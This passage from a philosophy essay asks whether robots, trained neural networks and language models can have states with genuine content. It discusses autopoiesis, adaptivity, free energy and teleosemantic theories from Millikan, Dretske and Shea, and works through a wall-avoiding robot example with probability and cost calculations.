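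The comparison with rivers leaves out a difference that the theory of autopoiesis describes. A bacterium's activity produces the parts that carry out that activity, so whether it finds sugar affects whether it survives. Villalobos can accept this and still deny that the bacterium *ought* to find sugar. The theory identifies, without reference to anyone's interests, a condition that affects the system's survival. But failing to meet that condition is an error only if survival is a standard for the system, which Maturana would not accept.

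### Doing badly without dying

Even with that step, autopoiesis alone provides a very crude standard. Maturana says a living system's organisation implies a prediction that the kinds of interaction it depends on will happen again. If they do not, the system disintegrates. A bacterium's organisation "predicts" sugar in this sense, but the prediction can fail only if the bacterium dies.

Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, points out that self-maintenance is all or nothing. A starving cell and a thriving one are both autopoietic, so the concept does not explain how things can go better or worse for a cell. He adds a second condition, adaptivity, defined as a system's capacity to detect whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and to act to stay within them.

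Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy store reaches zero. One bacterium has 8 units left and is losing one a minute, while another has 3 and is gaining one a minute. The first has more energy, but only it needs to change direction. If it responds to the falling store by turning round, it is adaptive. If it carries on, it has made a mistake that it can survive and may still have time to correct.

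A bacterium that responds only to its receptors will stay near the useless substance as long as the receptors remain occupied. One that also responds to its energy store can leave when the store runs low. Adaptivity therefore lets the system respond to failure, but it does not yet explain what the receptors' activity represents.

Adaptivity also seems easy to build into a machine, since an engineer can make a robot return to its charger before its battery runs down. Di Paolo would reply that the engineer chose the limit the robot stays within. In his account, adaptivity matters because it protects a system that produces itself and so sets its own limits.

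### Directedness without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that simple organisms are directed at things in their surroundings but deny that this involves content. Schlicht (2018) explains in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* that they reserve content for states that can be accurate or inaccurate. They hold that such states appear only in creatures with language and the social practices that go with it. Without these, they take an organism's intentionality to be an attitude of the whole organism, shown in its behaviour.

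On Hutto and Myin's view, the bacterium is directed at sugar and can fail to get it, but none of its states is false. Sugar matters to the bacterium even though none of its states has content about sugar. This reverses the case of the soft-drink machine in Panama, whose states had content, but only for its users.

Schlicht agrees that directedness and representation are distinct, but for a different reason. He holds that whole organisms are directed, while the mechanisms inside them may or may not represent. A creature without representations can be directed only at things that exist. Being directed at something that does not exist requires the right kind of neural and cognitive mechanisms. He also rejects the enactivist claim that all living things are cognitive, partly because he wants to leave room for artificial intelligence.

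Another criticism, from Evan Thompson (cited by Schlicht), is that Hutto and Myin wrongly assume that all content has conditions of correctness. Thompson draws on the phenomenological tradition for a kind of content that is not a proposition and need not be correct or incorrect. Such content may well exist, but it would not be intentional content as defined here, because it could not be wrong.

Hutto and Myin's account seems sufficient for the bacterium. Its receptors, swimming and metabolism explain both its successes and its failures, and calling one of its states false adds nothing to the explanation. Content is harder to do without when a jay returns to where it hid a nut and a squirrel has already taken it. The jay is searching for a nut that is no longer there, so its present surroundings cannot explain what it is looking for. Some state inside the jay has to carry over from the past,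 and it is natural to call that state out of date.

### The argument from missing needs

The most direct application of these ideas to robots is an argument by Ziemke and Sharkey. They mention a robot that follows the calling song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. Nobody supposes that the robot wants to mate. The behaviour has a point for the cricket, they say, but for the robot it has one only in the eyes of an observer. Their general argument runs roughly as follows:

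1. A system interprets a sign correctly or incorrectly only if there is a criterion of success.
2. For an organism, its own biological needs provide the criterion.
3. A trained robot has no such needs. A designer starts the training, determines how it works and judges the result.
4. Learning can preserve a system's autonomy but cannot create it, so training does not give the robot a criterion of its own.
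5. It is therefore highly questionable whether anything has content for the robot itself.

The first premise reflects the requirement that content allow for error. But an action can succeed when the state behind it is inaccurate, and fail when the state is accurate. A rabbit that runs from every rustle in the grass will usually be running from the wind, but may live longer because it runs. A tick can correctly detect a dog, drop onto it and be shaken off. A criterion for successful action is therefore not automatically a criterion for accurate representation, although an account of content could use the first to build the second.

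The cricket is a problem for the second premise. A female who follows the song uses energy and may meet a predator, and she could survive without mating. Following the song serves reproduction, which Maturana says is not essential to the living organisation. Ziemke and Sharkey write that the behaviour is meaningful for the cricket "(or its species)", but a species has no metabolism to maintain. "Biological needs" therefore covers both staying alive and leaving offspring, but autopoiesis explains only staying alive.

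The third premise combines a claim about the designer with a claim about needs. The designer's role is not decisive, since a farmer decides which sheep will breed, yet a sheep's hunger is its own. Ziemke and Sharkey recount a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg in which no one judges the robots. They drive around on a table, and some fall off. Someone picks up robots at random from those still on the table, copies them with small errors, and puts both original and copy back. The robots gradually get better at staying on the table, but it is hard to see why falling off would be bad for a robot that still works afterwards. The premise depends on the robot's lack of needs, so the argument might not apply to a robot with needs, even if someone had designed and tested it.

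The fourth premise is too strong as a general principle. The first cells presumably arose from non-autonomous chemicals, so autonomy can develop in something that lacked it. It is more convincing to claim only that changing a network's weights does not make the robot produce its own parts. Meeden's car, for example, learned to seek a light but did not start to maintain its wheels.

Ziemke and Sharkey state their conclusion cautiously and apply it to the robots of their day. Their conclusion assumes that a robot's own criterion of success can only come from needs. Someone who thinks that learning can give an internal state a function, whether or not the learner is alive, will reject this assumption.

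### Could a machine have something to lose?

If needs are what matters, must a machine be alive to have them? Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, considers a humanoid robot that grows up in a family, learns the names of the people and the dog, picks up phrases from the neighbours' children and perhaps goes to school. The cognitive scientist Jordan Zlatev had argued that a robot with a sufficiently human body and upbringing might acquire meaning, since there is no good reason to think that only biological systems can have intentionality.

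Ziemke disagrees, partly because the robot still runs computer programs and so remains open to Searle's Chinese room argument. His other reason, which owes more to autopoiesis, is that only the robot's software develops, while its body remains a "dead" piece of equipment that does not grow and is poorly integrated with the software. He thinks it would be more natural to try to create artificial autopoietic systems, although these would be very unlike people. This proposal, too, implies that autonomy can arise in something people have made.

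Margaret Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) distinguishes three senses of metabolism. In the weakest, a system depends on energy. In the second, it collects, stores and budgets its own energy. In the third, it also uses that energy to build and maintain its own body. A robot could metabolise in the second sense, but Boden thinks the third would exclude robots that are not biochemical.

Something close to the second sense existed by 1950. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two electronic "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which Ziemke and Sharkey describe. The tortoises approached moderate light and avoided bright light, except when their batteries were low. Then the bright light in their hutch attracted them, and they could recharge there.

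Suppose the robot in the room also has to find its own charger. A turn uses 1 unit of charge and a collision uses 20. On the day when its hidden unit becomes active 190 times near a wall and 10 times in glare, turning every time uses 200 units. If each missed turn near a wall led to a collision, never turning would use 190 × 20 = 3,800 units. The habit of turning therefore benefits the robot, but it wastes 10 units on the turns in glare. If keeping its battery charged is the robot's own need, those turns are bad for the robot regardless of what its owner thinks.

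The difficult question is whether the need is the robot's own. When the battery is empty, the robot stops, but its parts remain intact and anyone can start it again. A starved cell usually falls apart. Enactivists call the cell's existence precarious, because the processes that make it up would run down without the activity they jointly sustain. A flat battery mainly threatens the robot's activity, not its existence. The contrast is imperfect because some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism. But a spore that germinates has to resume producing itself, which a recharged robot does not.

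A network could also regulate something other than energy. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo evolved simulated robots that approached lights. Whenever a unit's activity left a certain range, that unit's connections began to change. He then swapped the left and right light sensors, which at first made the robots go the wrong way. The swap pushed units out of their range, their connections changed, and the robots could eventually approach the lights again, although he had not evolved them to handle the swap.

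These networks responded to disturbances of their own activity. But the range was part of the experimental design, and a unit that stayed outside it would have continued to exist. The robots therefore show adaptivity without the self-production that was supposed to make adaptivity matter.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an artificial agent must generate its own identity as a system at some level of description and regulate its interactions in relation to the limits of its viability. The phrase "at some level of description" leaves open whether the process has to be chemical. A pattern of activity that keeps itself going, such as a habit, might qualify. On this proposal, an engineer would have to set up conditions in which a system with needs could develop, rather than write down the agent's needs.

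Precarious self-maintenance without metabolism therefore seems possible in principle, but the activity of a pattern in a network would have to sustain the conditions the pattern depends on. Stability alone is not enough, because in an ordinary robot the power supply and the hardware sustain any pattern equally well, whether it makes the robot avoid walls or drive into them.

### Reproduction as the ultimate goal

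Van Hateren starts from reproduction, which avoids the difficulty about the cricket. An organism has a true fitness, $f_{\text{true}}$, meaning its expected rate of reproduction at the moment. He proposes that organisms also contain an estimate of it, $f_{\text{est}}$, which controls how much they change at random, both by mutation and by learning:

$$\text{variance of change} \propto \frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}$$

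If the estimate falls from 2 to 0.5, the variance becomes four times as large. An organism therefore changes little when it is doing well and tries more changes when it is doing badly. Most of those changes will make things worse, but the few that help can spread quickly through reproduction.

Van Hateren thinks this estimate is the source of all aboutness. The estimate is about true fitness because organisms whose estimates were unrelated to their true fitness would have died out. Anything that enters the estimate, such as signs of a predator, is about the corresponding factor in true fitness. The estimate can be wrong because it leaves out something that matters, measures it inaccurately, or includes something irrelevant, as when an animal treats a harmless shadow as dangerous.

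In van Hateren's simulations, the mechanism helps populations adapt, but this does not establish that real organisms use it. He assumes that the estimate is spread throughout the organism and need not be a single measurable variable, which makes it hard to find. Sterile animals are also a problem, because a mule can presumably be wrong about a shadow even though it has no chance of reproducing whatever it does. Van Hateren could appeal to the evolution of its parents' species, but then the mule's present fitness would no longer explain what its states are about.

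In van Hateren's theory, robots' symbols remain dependent on human goals if people reward the robots for moving fast and decide which ones to copy. To give robots aboutness of their own, we would have to let them reproduce by themselves and evolve their own estimates of fitness. Successful robots could then multiply rapidly and compete with us for resources, so he sees compelling reasons not to build them. He leaves open whether a goal that served people could produce aboutness in some other way.

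### Free energy and the beliefs of a cell

The free-energy principle offers a mathematical account of self-maintenance that does not mention metabolism. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, apply it to systems that persist far from equilibrium, as living things do. A statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, separates a system's internal states from the external states around it. The principle describes the internal states as encoding a probability distribution over the external ones, which they adjust to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. One standard way of writing it is:

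$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s)\big] - \ln p(s)$$

Here $\eta$ is the external state, $s$ is what the system senses, and $q$ is the distribution that its internal states encode. The first term measures how far $q$ is from the best distribution given a model of how sensations arise. The second is larger when the sensation is more surprising under that model.

To describe the robot this way, suppose its model gives a wall and an open floor equal prior probability, and a strong infrared reading has a probability of 0.9 near a wall and 0.1 otherwise. After a strong reading, the model's probability of a wall is 0.9. If the hidden unit encodes 0.9, the first term is zero and $F$ is about 0.69. If it encodes 0.5, $F$ is about 1.20. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore reduces free energy, and one can call 0.9 the robot's "belief" that there is a wall.

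Ramstead and colleagues say that beliefs of this kind have no truth conditions. We can describe the same process mathematically as both a physical flow of states and an updating of beliefs, so the system looks as if it were directed at its surroundings. They think this double description explains the aboutness of living systems without the scientist's gloss that Egan's account relies on.

When glare from the sunlit window causes the strong reading, 0.9 is still the best value the robot can reach under its model, so free energy is at its minimum although there is no wall. The formula compares the robot's belief with the best value under the model, not directly with the world. It would also give the same numbers if we replaced "wall" with "strong source of infrared" in the model, so the numbers don't determine which of the two the belief is about. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the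 hidden causes in a model need not exist in reality, and that scholars disagree about whether the organism uses the model or scientists use it to describe the organism.

The free energy account treats needs as expectations. A living system acts to bring about the sensations that are probable under its model, which for a fish are the sensations of being in water. A fish out of water dies, so its expectations are connected with its survival. An engineer can give a robot any expectations, including a preference for driving into walls, so reducing free energy does not by itself mean that anything is at stake for the robot.

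### Language models

Enactivists have criticised language models on similar grounds. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue that human language involves embodiment, participation with others and precariousness, and that language models have none of these. On this view, a speaker has something at stake in a conversation, such as a friendship or a reputation, but a language model does not.

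Ziemke and Sharkey's argument leads to the same conclusion. A wrong answer does not damage a model's weights or use up anything the model needs. A bad answer during training may lead to a change in the weights, and the developers may later withdraw the model, but they set the standard in both cases. A model's ability to write about hunger or fear of death is not evidence against this, because it could have learned to do so from people who have needs.

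A software agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would be a harder case. Much like Walter's tortoises, it would collect and budget a resource it needed to keep running, and a bad decision could stop it. It would still fall short of autopoiesis, because its files would remain intact when the money ran out and it would not make its own processors. But if adapting to a real limit is enough for meaning, the agent might qualify.

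Needs of this kind would also explain only a small part of what such an agent writes about. They might give it states about its account balance or the price of electricity, but they would not explain how it could have states about icebergs, which its survival does not depend on. The same gap exists for people, who can be wrong about the date of a distant battle without any effect on their metabolism.

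## Function: content fixed by learning or selection

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain a state's content by its function. A function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. For example, a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we call it defective. A state needs such a standard to be wrong about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), supporters usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. If learning is such a process, a trained robot's states could have content even though the robot is not alive and has no needs.

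These functions do not depend on anyone's purposes. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them to survive and reproduce, and that is why there are hearts today. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this kind of function a "proper function" and defines it by a thing's history, not only by its present properties or dispositions. A damaged heart keeps its function because the damage does not change its ancestry. Villalobos objected to finding norms in nature, but this norm is only a fact about the past and does not imply that anything ought to be otherwise.

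### From success to content

Suppose the robot learns from its collisions. On a teleosemantic account, its hidden unit could acquire content in five steps:

1. The unit becomes active on various occasions, and the motors respond by turning the robot.
2. On some of these occasions, the turn prevents a collision.
3. The turn helps on these occasions because there is an obstacle in the way.
4. Because such turns help, training strengthens the connections that produce them.
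5. The unit now has the function of being active when there is an obstacle in the way, and this condition is its content.

If sunlight later activates the unit on an empty floor, the unit keeps its content, but there is no obstacle, so it misrepresents.

The third step matters most because it excludes the content "wall or glare". Covariation could not exclude it, because glare activated the unit too. But turning away from glare never prevented a collision, so glare does not help to explain why training kept the unit's connections.

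The same reasoning applies to signals between animals. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other monkeys respond by running into a tree, looking up or looking down, respectively. According to *Teleosemantics*, these responses determine the content of the calls. Each call is true when the response to it would help a monkey survive.

### A unit that is usually wrong

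A signal does not have to be reliable to have this kind of content. Suppose there is a wall in the robot's path 10% of the time. The hidden unit becomes active in 90% of the cases with a wall and in 20% of the cases without one. In 1,000 cases we would expect:

| | Unit active | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No wall | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

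Only one activation in three is then correct:

$$P(\text{wall} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.27} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If a state meant whatever most often accompanied it, this unit would mean "no wall".

Whether learning lets the unit control the motors depends on how much charge turns and collisions use. As in the earlier battery example, suppose a turn uses 1 unit of charge and a collision uses 20. Suppose also that a turn near a wall always prevents a collision.

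| Policy | Turns | Collisions | Charge used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never turn | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Turn when the unit is active | 270 | 10 | 470 |
| Always turn | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Following the unit is by far the best of these policies. The 180 unnecessary turns waste 180 units of charge, but the other 90 turns save 19 units each, or 1,710 in total. The whole benefit comes from the cases with a wall, so walls explain why the connection to the motors was worth keeping, even though most activations are false alarms.

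With different penalties for collisions and turns, the unit might not acquire this function. When it is active, there is a wall one time in three, so turning is worthwhile only if a collision is more than 3 times as bad as a turn. When it is silent, there is a wall 10 times in 730, so if a collision were more than 73 times as bad as a turn, the robot would do better to turn all the time and ignore the unit. Outside the range from 3 to 73, the unit would correlate with walls exactly as before, but learning would not favour using it to control turning.

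### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Teleosemantic theories differ over which part of this story fixes the content. Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to one or more consumers, which selection or learning has fitted to each other. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beavers splash the water with their tails to warn other beavers, who dive for cover. Diving helps them if there is danger but otherwise wastes energy, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In a frog, the visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, which it could do in the past only when there was food in front of the frog. The state that triggers it therefore means "frog food", not "small dark moving thing".

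In the robot, the sensors and their connections produce the hidden unit's state, and the connections to the motors consume it. Turning helped when something would otherwise have blocked the robot, so the unit's content is "something here would block the robot". This content is false in sunlight and also beside a thin curtain that the robot could have driven through.

Millikan also requires representations to correspond to the world systematically. The waggle dance of honeybees varies in length and direction, and other bees adjust the distance and direction of their flights to match. Similarly, an activation of 1.6 turns the robot more sharply than one of 0.8. If sharper turns helped when obstacles were closer, the activation represents how close an obstacle is, and can do so more or less accurately. Past success also rules out that the activation represents the water in a kettle, because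 the water does not explain why any of the robot's turns helped. Structural resemblance alone could not rule this out.

Deriving content from the consumer's success has some awkward consequences. A frog needs oxygen to catch a fly, but the state that triggers its strike is presumably not about oxygen. Some of Millikan's interpreters reply that a state's content includes only conditions specific to the occasions when it occurs, which excludes oxygen because it is always present. An infected fly can also harm the frog, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system is not sensitive to anything that carries information about infection, so it cannot have the function of signalling that a fly is uninfected.

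The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a harder case. A mutation gives some imaginary creatures, the kimu, a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, even though red triggers it. Likewise, if a red lamp stood beside a robot's charger, and learning kept the robot's approach to red light because it led to a full battery, the state behind the approach would mean "charger" and not "red light".

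### Dretske: indicators recruited by learning

Dretske starts from the information a state carries about the world, which he calls indication. A state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of the condition when the state occurs is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate something false. To allow for misrepresentation, Dretske proposes that a state represents a condition when it has the *function* of indicating it, which it can fail to perform. Learning can give a state this function by connecting the state to a movement because of what the state indicates. This improves on his earlier theory, in which content depended only on what activated the state during the learning period.

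The wall unit is a problem for this proposal because the probability that a wall is present when the unit is active is only 1/3. Kim Sterelny, whom Cash quotes, defended Dretske by arguing that a correlation is not unreliable merely because it could fail, since otherwise no physical device would be reliable. This defence does not cover the wall unit, which actually does fail. Dretske could restrict the background conditions to times when the blinds are down and only a wall activates the unit, but he would then have to specify those conditions without just listing the cases in which the unit is right. Millikan does not need such restrictions, because her theory requires a wall to be there only often enough for the consumer to have benefited.

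Dretske noticed another difficulty for his own account. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. A nearby bar magnet can lead them up to their death. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating low-oxygen sediment. But they indicate the sediment only by indicating the local magnetic field, so selection for one was also selection for the other. The magnets still indicate the field correctly after the bar magnet has changed it. Similarly, the robot's hidden unit indicates an obstacle only by indicating strong infrared.

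In 1986 Dretske replied that a creature can represent the more distant condition only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. Suppose the robot also gets a bumper and an echo sounder, and learns to use them to activate the same unit. If it could use only these three sensors, the unit might mean "infrared, pressure or an echo". If it could always learn to use new ones, no fixed list of signals would cover everything the unit had the function of indicating, but every signal would still indicate an obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution controversial and notes that it seems to deny content to inborn perceptual systems. Dretske later appeared to drop the requirement as a general condition. Millikan can answer more simply that obstacles block robots and infrared does not.

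### Shea: functions stabilised by feedback

Nicholas Shea combines functions with the correlations and resemblances that grounding theories rely on. In his theory, functions are first of all outcomes that a whole system achieves, such as finding food or avoiding collisions. The system must achieve the outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, which can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to an organism's survival.

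An internal state then represents a condition if the system can exploit a relation between the two, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence, and if this relation helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. Shea thinks these features occur together because the processes that stabilise outcomes favour robust ones, and relying on exploitable relations and internal computations is a good way to achieve robustness.

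The three ways of stabilising an outcome usually occur together. A chickadee that finds the food it has hidden does something that evolution favoured, that the bird has learned, and that keeps it alive. But a rat will learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, although this neither feeds it nor helps it reproduce. Shea accepts that the rat's behaviour has a function, if a less typical one. He restricts the survival condition to organisms, but he doesn't restrict the learning condition in this way, so the theory can apply to a robot.

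Feedback has stabilised the robot's collision avoidance, and the unit's weak correlation with walls helps to explain how the robot avoids them. Shea's account does not need a separate consumer to fix the content, which is useful in a network where it may be hard to tell which part produces a state and which part uses it. It is more doubtful that the behaviour is robust in Shea's sense, because he does not count slightly different readings of the same kind as different inputs. A robot with only infrared sensors therefore barely qualifies, and Meeden's car, which has touch and light sensors, is a better candidate.

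### Gradient descent as selection

Evolved networks fit the usual idea of selection because some members of a population leave more copies than others. Most networks instead learn by gradient descent, which involves a single network and no reproduction. Backpropagation calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and gradient descent moves the weight slightly in that direction.

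The wall unit shows what this does to a single weight. Let $w$ be the weight from the unit to the motors, scaled so that $w$ is also the probability that the robot turns when the unit is active. With the earlier costs, the average charge used per case is:

$$\text{cost} = 0.27\,w + 20\,(0.1 - 0.09\,w) = 2 - 1.53\,w$$

The first term penalises turning and the second penalises collisions. Since a larger $w$ reduces the total, gradient descent raises $w$ until it reaches its maximum of 1. The slope of −1.53 is the sum of −1.71 from the cases with a wall and +0.18 from the cases without one. If the penalty for a collision were only 2 units, the slope would be +0.09 and $w$ would fall to zero.

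The connection therefore exists because of its effects when there was a wall, which is the kind of explanation that a function requires. Evolution still differs from gradient descent because it tries out actual variants, whereas the gradient is calculated for small changes that the network may never have tried. Justin Garson, whose view is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that selection does not require copying, only a process that retains some things rather than others, as may happen with connections in the brain. Gradient descent strengthens and weakens connections by degrees instead of keeping or discarding them whole, but it is hard to see why this should prevent them from acquiring functions.

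Training does not give every part of a network a function. If the hidden unit that tracked the size of a box without affecting the wheels had outgoing weights of zero throughout training, changes to its incoming weights could not have affected the error, so gradient descent would not have changed them. The unit's effects would then not explain why it kept responding to size, so according to teleosemantics it would have no content.

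The content also depends on what the feedback measures. Suppose the trainer punishes the robot for high infrared readings instead of for collisions. Glare then incurs the same penalty as a wall, and turning away from either reduces it. The unit would acquire the function of signalling strong infrared, so its activity in glare would be correct. By this reasoning, the states that Meeden's scoring shaped were about the level of light, not about a lamp. For a language model, next-token training would first of all give internal states functions in predicting text.

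In *Selected Self-Organization and Evolutionary Constructivism*, Rocha contrasts self-organisation alone with self-organisation under selection. A system left to itself can settle only into the attractors its structure allows. To classify a changing environment in new ways, it has to change its structure, and Rocha argues that only an external influence has made such changes useful, such as a learning procedure or an environment in which some variants fail. He adds that selection acts on what an internal state enables the system to do, not on the pattern of activity itself.

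The two-unit map that sorted infrared readings is close to self-organisation without selection. Nothing further happened when a unit won, so the "near" unit did not acquire the function of signalling nearness. It could acquire that function if the robot used the unit for steering and feedback strengthened the connection. So the external influence that makes a network less self-organised in the strict sense may also give its states content.

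Selection acts on a state's effects, and we still need an argument like the five steps above to get from those effects to the state's content. Rocha calls this process a selection of semantics because he thinks it acts on what internal states stand for, but this seems too strong.

### Whose function is it?

Someone chose to penalise collisions, so perhaps the unit's function and content come from that person. Shea also recognises functions that come from deliberate design, but he leaves them out of his explanation of original content because a designer's intentions already have content.

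Dennett responds to this kind of worry with a thought experiment. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a robot to keep you safe in hibernation until then. It must find energy, avoid dangers and deal with situations you cannot foresee, so it may have to form plans you never thought of. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived content because you built it to serve your interests, then our own content is derived too. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes us as survival machines for our genes, so evolution is our designer much as you are the robot's.

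The marks on a thermometer get their content from the manufacturer's thoughts, but evolution has no thoughts, so it had no content to pass on to us. If our states have content because of selection, then selection can create new content. We need to know whether training the robot also created new content or only passed on the engineer's idea of an obstacle.

To find out, suppose the engineer wants the robot to avoid walls but makes a mistake in her program, so that the robot earns points for collisions. It learns to drive into walls, and its hidden unit acquires the function of helping it do so, contrary to her intentions. Or suppose she trains the robot correctly and sells it to someone who uses it to find walls. The unit keeps the function it acquired in training unless someone trains the robot again, whereas the content of the soft-drink machine's states changed with its users when it moved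 to Panama. The engineer's thoughts explain why collisions were penalised, but given that penalty, we can explain the unit's connections without mentioning her thoughts.

People also learn from feedback that someone else designed. A volunteer in a psychology experiment may learn to press F for one picture and J for another because the experimenter awards points worth money. We would not conclude that the volunteer's learned response has content only for the experimenter. Still, the points affect the volunteer because she wants the money, whereas the robot's penalties affect it because a program changes its weights.

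This difference matters to anyone who thinks that only a system with needs of its own can have content. Teleosemantics requires only a history of success, by whatever standard determined the feedback. On this view, the designer helped cause the unit's content, but that content does not depend on how she or anyone else interprets the unit.

### Swampman and copied weights

Because these theories appeal to history, they imply that two networks with identical weights can differ in content. Davidson accepted a similar conclusion about Swampman, an accidental duplicate of himself that he believed would have no thoughts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, consider this case especially relevant to artificial systems, which did not evolve biologically.

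A new robot with weights copied from another robot is the easier case. The new robot has never hit anything, but its weights have their values because those values prevented collisions in the original. Millikan's account of function covers copies, since a new heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did. The copied unit therefore has the same content as the original.

Dorffner and Prem hold that concepts copied without the original network's sensors would lose some or all of their function. Teleosemantics instead distinguishes having a function from being able to perform it. If the engineer attached thermometers to the copied network instead of infrared sensors, its hidden unit would still have the function of signalling obstacles but would be unable to perform it, like a damaged heart that cannot pump blood.

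Now suppose a random-number generator happens to produce the trained robot's weights. If the network had 20 weights and each had to fall within a particular hundredth of its range, the chance of this would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. The resulting robot would avoid walls as well as the trained one, but teleosemantics implies that its states would have no content, because neither learning nor selection had kept them for what they did.

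Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts the corresponding result for Swampman. Swampman has no settled content at first, but he can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises what works. The chance robot might never acquire any, because engineers often fix a network's weights before using it. If an engineer tested a thousand random networks and kept this one because it avoided walls, that might count as selection, and the network's hidden unit would then gain a function although nothing inside the robot had changed.

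The sensor readings, weights and motors explain why the wheels turn at a particular moment, whatever the robot's history, so it seems strange to use content that depends on history to explain the same thing. Dretske distinguishes what triggers a movement from what set up the system so that this trigger produces it. In the trained robot, the unit is connected to the motors because turning in response to it prevented collisions, while in the chance robot only luck explains the connection. Content can help explain how the trained robot came to be set up this way without being an extra cause in the circuits.

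One could try to avoid the problem by defining functions as future effects that would help the system or that feedback would strengthen. Shea objects that this would yield far too many functions, because almost any effect might help in some circumstances. Future effects also cannot explain why a system does something now.

A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when they assign functions. By the same reasoning, if someone retrains the robot to push boxes into a corner, the new training determines the unit's function.

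Swampman reveals a drawback of teleosemantics but does not refute it. We also attribute content to a system to predict what it will do, and this works as well for the chance robot as for the trained one, since both will treat a box as an obstacle. Those who want content to capture present abilities have reason to prefer something like Dennett's real patterns, which do not depend on how the system came about.

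### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics assumes a system that already represents things, and explains only why that system's states have one content and not another. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have any states with content, and calls this transition representation genesis. Such a state must be about something, and the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about. The state must also be able to misrepresent by the standards of the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement.

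Wu agrees that natural selection does not presuppose content. But selection can fix a state's content only if the system already uses the state to guide behaviour in the right way, and Wu thinks that such a system is already using representations. Explaining this use by earlier selection requires an earlier system that used its states in the same way, and so on. Wu finds a similar pattern in several other theories, including the view that the brain represents the world by predicting its sensory input.

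Every explanation has to take something for granted, but Wu thinks that teleosemantics becomes circular when people use it to explain the origin of representation. Wu illustrates the difference with an example from biology. Geneticists could use genes to explain heredity before they knew what genes were made of, but it would be circular to explain the first thing that replicated by appealing to genetic replication.

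The wall unit illustrates a possible reply. Suppose that $w$ is zero before training, so the unit has no effect on the motors and nothing uses its state. Gradient descent then raises $w$, and the unit begins to turn the robot. We can describe this process in terms of weights, losses and walls, without assuming a state that is already about anything. The motors use the unit's state only in the sense that they respond to it and the results affect whether the connection remains.

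Wu could object that this describes a physical process but does not explain why its result counts as a representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, supporters of teleosemantics usually want to say what content really is, as chemists do for water. If content consists in having the right kind of function, then once a state has that function, nothing more is needed to explain why it has content. The Swampman case shows that this account is open to dispute, but the account is not circular.

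Wu might also classify the unit's activity as a statistical encoding, a state that reflects regularities in the training data but that the system does not use in a way sensitive to its content. The motors respond only to a number. Muscles likewise respond only to nerve signals, and we do not conclude from this that animals cannot use representations. If sensitivity to content required more than the right kind of response to a vehicle, it is hard to see how any physical system could have it.

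The requirement that the system's own organisation detect error is harder to meet. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, nothing in the robot distinguishes the 90 turns that prevented a collision from the 180 that were unnecessary. The unit was wrong on those 180 occasions because of how it acquired its function, but the robot has no access to that history and cannot detect the errors.

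## Error that the system itself can detect

The robot with fixed weights cannot distinguish its 180 unnecessary turns from the 90 that prevented a collision. According to Bickhard's theory of interactivism, the hidden unit therefore represents nothing for the robot.

Most philosophers of content require that a representation can be wrong. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, also requires that the system itself can detect the error, which he calls system-detectable error. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2008) asks only that the system detect errors "however fallibly and occasionally". He argues that if nothing can be false for a system, nothing can be true for it either. He adds that a system cannot learn from errors it cannot detect.

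Macbeth can detect his own error. He sees a dagger, reaches for it and feels nothing there. *Representation and rationality* contrasts him with frogs, which may be unable to detect failure when they snap at the wrong thing.

### The case against encodings

Bickhard's Morse code example showed that a code gets its content from something its users already understand. His neutrino example extends the point to natural correspondences, which don't depend on anyone's agreement. A detector in a mine counts neutrinos from the sun. The count depends by physical law on fusion in the sun, but nothing in the count specifies what it corresponds to, so it informs only physicists who already know about neutrinos, fusion and the relation between them.

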